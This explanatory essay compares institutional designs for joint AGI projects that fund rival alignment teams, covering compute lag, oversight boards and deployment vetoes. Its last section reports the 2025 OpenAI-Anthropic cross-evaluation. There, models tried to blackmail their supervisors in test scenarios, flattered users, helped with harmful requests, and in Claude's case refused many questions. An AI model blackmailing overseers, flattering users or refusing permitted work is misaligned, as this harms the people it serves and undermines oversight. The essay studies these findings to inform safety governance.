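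A new director would spend three months refining a plan with independent experts and defending it to the laboratory's leaders. If they approved it, the programme would run for five to seven years, with reviews at agreed milestones. Petropoulos and colleagues want programmes that companies and universities are unlikely to take on, and would be satisfied if only about a tenth succeeded. If ten programmes each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 65%.

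The laboratory would reserve at least a quarter of its resources for foundational work, such as interpretability and networks with mathematical guarantees, because funding tends to shift towards work that produces quick results. A quarter of the full proposed budget would be almost €9 billion.

Programmes would share the laboratory's computers, top managers and security rules, but have their own directors, staff and plans. Less sensitive programmes would mostly work through networks of universities and companies in several countries. Programmes whose results could help attackers would almost always have in-house teams with very little outside collaboration. Programmes that scaled up large models would often be in-house too.

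An unusual idea could do well here, because its director would have years to work on it and nobody would expect most programmes to succeed. The laboratory would have more difficulty turning an idea into a large system. An open programme might show that a method works on small models, but a closed team might then build the large one, and the method's inventors and critics could see little of that work. Nobody should deploy a method with a 90% chance of failing, even though that failure rate is acceptable for research programmes.

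The 25% minimum also applies to foundational work as a whole, so leaders could spend all of it on interpretability and still keep their promise.

### One base model, several trainers

A proposal from the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's article would divide AI development by stage. A single project would do all frontier pretraining in the West, check the resulting base model for catastrophic risks, and do very little else. More than five companies would then post-train the model, build products on it and check the safety of particular uses.

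The proposal's main purpose is to prevent a monopoly from using its AI to gain profits and political influence. But it would also suit alignment methods that work after pretraining. One company could train the same base model on a constitution and another on a rulebook, and neither would have to pay for pretraining.

Giving rival teams the same starting weights would also make their alignment methods easier to compare. Today, models' cheating rates depend on much more than alignment training. If five companies started with the same weights, any difference in behaviour would have to come from what they did afterwards.

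But the companies would inherit any flaws in the base model, and they couldn't use a method that needed different pretraining. The plan might not end the race either. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that progress now depends heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training and on letting models use more computing power when they answer. Companies could therefore keep racing in the same stage where they do their alignment work.

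The most serious weakness in this division of labour is that the pretraining project would still do enough post-training to make AI agents that carry out AI research. The project alone would align these agents, which might be the first to use each new base model and might do much of the work on its successor. A fault in the project's alignment method could then spread to later models before any company had trained them. The project could reduce this risk by having two or three companies each align some of the research agents, with each company's agents checking the work of another's.

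### Several companies under contract

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. If it hired several, each would keep its own staff, managers and methods, while the project would supply the money and chips and limit what the companies could write into an AI's constitution. Under the draft treaty Forethought published, the project would own all the resulting work, including the models.

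This design is attractive because the rival teams already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have alignment teams with different habits and opinions, and a new institution might take years to build anything similar.

NASA's experience shows how valuable a second contractor can be. In 2014 it hired Boeing, for up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for up to $2.6 billion, to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing didn't fly one until 2024, and because of problems with its capsule, NASA sent the capsule home empty and brought the two astronauts back with SpaceX. If NASA had hired only Boeing, which it had agreed to pay more, it would have had to keep buying seats from Russia.

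A funder can also drop its second contractor. For years Congress paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter, although the Pentagon thought one engine was enough. The Pentagon cancelled the alternative in 2011.

MacAskill's voting rules would only partly protect a second AI contractor. Choosing a company requires two-thirds of the votes, but dividing the chips between companies isn't on his list of major decisions, so the United States could decide that alone. It could give one contractor so few chips that the contract hardly mattered.

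Because the project would own the results, it could give one contractor's method to the others. This would weaken the reward for developing a new method, as open research would under Plan A. A company that lost its contract might also have to leave its best work behind, and the ban on frontier training outside the project would stop it from starting again at the same scale.

### A network of laboratories

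*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes the loosest of the four designs. A group of democracies would fund several independent nonprofit laboratories to develop safe AI that could defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals.

The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards, and perhaps pool their computing power and part of their funding. Each laboratory would otherwise run itself, and none could use its AI to seek military or economic dominance.

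Bengio argues that research works best when groups pursue different approaches independently and share their findings. He also wants to avoid a single point of failure. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, the others would have at least equally capable AI to use against it.

That last argument holds only if the other laboratories' AI is safe. If all the laboratories had used the same training method, and that method caused the failure, the defenders might have the same fault. The argument also depends on AI being able to defend people about as easily as it can attack them, which may not be true of biological weapons, for example.

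The umbrella organisation could also become a weak point because, as in the looser version of MAGIC, the laboratories' real independence would depend on who divided the pooled chips.

Bengio has since put his main effort into one approach, Scientist AI, but he still supports work on others. "The stakes are so high, we should try multiple approaches," he said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences for frontier AI, for developers to show independent experts that their systems are safe, and for joint work on AI that is safe by design. He didn't ask for a network of laboratories.

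A small part of such a network may nevertheless be forming. A week before the speech, LawZero (2026), Bengio's nonprofit, announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million. It will use the money to open an office in Berlin and set up a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). LawZero is independent and has funding from two democracies, as Bengio wanted in 2023, but a network would need several laboratories like it.

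Bengio (2026) says in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, that LawZero is "running our own race" and plans to raise billions more. The two governments have so far committed a little over US$200 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

### How far behind would a challenger be?

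Suppose a project gives 60% of its computing power to its main system and 10% to each of four challengers. If every team uses the same fraction of its share for its largest training run, each challenger's largest run will be a sixth the size of the main system's.

The time this represents depends on how fast the largest runs are growing. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a forecast that developers will be able to train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power by 2030. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this implies growth of about 3.7-fold a year. The challenger's lag, in years, is then

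ln 6 / ln 3.7 ≈ 1.4

or about 16 months. Epoch AI has estimated recent growth at nearer fivefold a year, but growth could also slow if chips or electricity ran short.

| Yearly growth in the largest training runs | Lag with 10% each | Lag if the challengers take turns with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 23 months | 5 months |
| 3.7-fold | 16 months | 4 months |
| 5-fold | 13 months | 3 months |

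The last column shows what would happen if each challenger had the whole 40% for three months a year, instead of 10% all year. It could do a run two-thirds the size of the main one with the same amount of computing over the year. However, it would then have to wait nine months for its next turn, which would be frustrating if the first run went wrong.

Supporting the challengers would slow the main system only modestly. With all the project's chips, it could do runs 1.67 times as large, which at 3.7-fold annual growth would put it less than five months further ahead. An exclusive project whose main purpose is to gain time for safety could probably accept that delay. The delay would be a much more serious problem for an additional project with competitors close behind.

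These figures assume that all the teams divide their allowances in the same way, but they needn't. If the main team put only a tenth of its computing into final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would use 6% of the project's total. A challenger could match that out of its 10%, but would have only 4% left for experiments, compared with the main team's 54%. It could then train an equally large model, but might not have run enough experiments to know how to train it well.

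### Would the results carry over?

A sixfold difference in computing power is large by AI companies' own standards. Hastings-Woodhouse compares how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could grow before three companies' safety frameworks required them to test a model again. The limit was a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. If the teams used equally efficient algorithms, the main system would have six times the effective compute of a challenger's model, enough to reach or pass all three limits. The companies wrote these rules to detect dangerous abilities, but new abilities can also make an alignment method fail. A method that relies on a model's written reasoning might work well for a challenger but fail on a main system that can solve the same problems without writing anything down.

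Bad results on small models would probably carry over to larger ones better than good results would. If a method can't stop a small model from deceiving people, there is usually little reason to expect it to do better on a larger one. Exceptions include methods that require a model to reason about its own rules, which may work only once the model can reason well.

A challenger could provide better evidence by testing its method on models of several sizes. If it trained models with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the project's computing power, and deception became rarer with each increase, the project would have some reason to expect further improvement at 60%. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests that methods that keep working as models grow would be evidence that alignment is relatively easy. But a trend can stop without warning, so the project should still train a full-size model with the winning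 method and test that model before deploying it.

The project could also give challengers unequal shares. Three teams whose methods begin after pretraining could use copies of the main base model and perhaps manage with 5% each. That would leave 25% for a team that needed its own pretraining. That team would then lag by about eight months, half as long as with an equal share.

### Who chooses, and on what evidence?

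A project that funds rival teams still has to choose between their methods. The director is a poor judge if the main system is the director's own idea.

The European blueprint divides oversight among several bodies. Each programme would have a panel of independent experts to evaluate its progress. A separate deployment board of experts would advise on which systems to scale up and deploy, and a board of government representatives would approve the most important of those decisions. But the research director would appoint the programme panels, and the laboratory's executive director could dismiss the research director. The executive director would not control the deployment board's members, so a team whose method the leaders disliked would have more reason to trust that board than its programme panel.

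Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger separation. She was writing about a project run by the American government, but most of her safeguards would also suit a joint one. One group would audit the alignment methods and look for ways they might only appear to work. Another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage but would not be responsible for reducing it. She thinks this matters because people who have to weigh a risk against other goals may come to see the risk differently.

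A board of technical experts would make the final decision and have legal authority to say no. At each checkpoint, such as before pretraining or before staff began using a new model internally, the developers would have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. Approval would require more than a simple majority of the board.

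Requiring a safety case would allow the board to reject every candidate, because a safety case has to meet a fixed standard, whereas an ordinary contest rewards the best entry even if all the entries are bad. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Governments that had promised their voters AGI might be tempted to lower the standard instead.

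A contest between different methods also needs tests that don't favour one of them. If the board judged every model by its written reasoning, a system designed to be safe without such reasoning could lose even if it were safe. Each team could instead state beforehand what result would count against its own method, and rival teams could write further tests that the team wouldn't see in advance.

### What happens to the losers?

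Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to alignment because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge if one direction looked especially promising.

Merging the losing teams into the winning one would give the winning method more people, but it would also turn its best-informed critics into its developers. The project would do better to keep at least some losing teams separate until the winning method had worked for a while at full scale. For example, it could promise them two more years of funding and the right to test their methods on the new system. If the winning method failed, the project would have people who could start on an alternative at once.

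A losing team should keep its chips if its method was less convincing than the winner's but has not been shown to be wrong. If the method has clearly failed its own test, the team should lose them, or the project will end up supporting teams only because they already exist.

### Could a team block deployment?

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped immediately. The request would go to a senior colleague on duty, who would have no contact with the model, so that the model could not manipulate them. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets any production line worker stop the line.

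The project would also have a formal way to settle technical disagreements. A panel, ideally of people outside the dissenter's chain of command, would hear the objection. Someone else could present it to keep the dissenter anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal.

These rules would let a rival team delay a system but not stop it permanently. A permanent veto would be risky, because a team might object to a competitor's system out of self-interest or overconfidence in its own. Suppose four rival teams judge independently, and each objects to 20% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones. If one objection could block a deployment, only 41% of safe systems would get through, along with 6% of unsafe ones. If blocking took two objections, those figures would rise to 82% and 31%.

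If deployment could be catastrophic and the project has time to spare, the stricter rule may well be worth the delay. Otherwise, a reasonable compromise would let a single team delay deployment by a month or two and require the board to answer the team's objection in writing.

### One owner and one political fate

Even well-protected rival teams inside a joint project depend on the same institution. Hastings-Woodhouse and the European blueprint both give researchers considerable freedom, but the people who grant that freedom can usually withdraw it. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, two-thirds of the votes could change the treaty, including any rule guaranteeing computing power to rival teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it had been promised, even though nobody formally withdrew the promise.

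Tighter security could bring the teams together even if nobody meant to reduce their variety. Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to decide in advance how it will change as AI becomes more dangerous. One change they consider is a complete overhaul of security, which might require wider clearances, more vetting or more centralisation. This could be sensible protection against spies, but it would also restrict contact with outside critics just when the systems were becoming powerful enough for a bad alignment method to do the most harm.

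Rival teams that depend on the same project can also disappear together. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built accelerator in Texas on which the government had spent about $2 billion. Two separate collaborations, SDC and GEM, were designing detectors for it, much as ATLAS and CMS were doing at CERN. The cancellation ended both because both needed the accelerator. Many of their physicists later moved to CERN, which had its own funders, but researchers on an exclusive worldwide AI project would have no separately funded counterpart to move to.

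A joint project could give its rival alignment teams some protection against being closed or losing their computing power. Different member countries could each pay one team directly, so that no single vote could close them all. The treaty could also delay any cut to a team's guaranteed computing power by two years. MacAskill's plan allows some frontier training outside the project with the project's approval, so the founders could approve one outside laboratory in advance, under the same security and safety conditions as the project's own teams. The project would then have an outside critic with comparable models, but also one more developer to guard.

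### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

An exercise in the summer of 2025 gives some idea of what an outside critic can contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment and safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published its findings in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, were on the whole at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including ones about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model from either company except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In artificial scenarios designed to tempt them, all the models at least sometimes tried to blackmail the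 people supervising them.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to reveal false claims, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more mistakes. The Claude models were generally easier to trick into breaking their rules than o3 and o4-mini were.

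The Claude results show how a company can make a choice in training without its own staff noticing. A developer that measured only false claims would have considered Claude's caution a clear success, while one that measured only helpfulness would have preferred OpenAI's models. The comparison showed both the benefit and the drawback of that caution. However, the companies warned against treating the results as a precise ranking, because each had more experience testing its own models and had designed many of the tests around them.

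An internal team could have run nearly all these tests. It could have done better in some ways, because neither company had the other's model weights or training records. It could also have tested the models before release. GPT-4o had been public for more than a year when Anthropic published its findings, so any harm caused by the model's help could already have happened.

But an internal team would have needed separately trained models to compare. If a project had only one main system and some small challengers, a flaw that affected every large model might look like a normal property of AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were built on different base models, and their developers had made different decisions about when a model should refuse.

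Publication would have been less certain too. Anthropic told the public that some of its competitor's models were as well aligned as its own, and that others would help with dangerous requests. An internal team could report the same facts to its board, but the board would decide whether anyone else heard them and might have good security reasons to refuse to release them. A project could reduce this problem by letting rival teams publish their findings after a fixed delay, with only dangerous technical details removed.

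The exercise also depended on goodwill between competitors. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models over an alleged breach of its terms, though Anthropic said OpenAI could still use them for safety testing. A joint project could require its internal teams to give each other access for such testing. Governments could also require that competitors test a company's frontier model before the company releases it.
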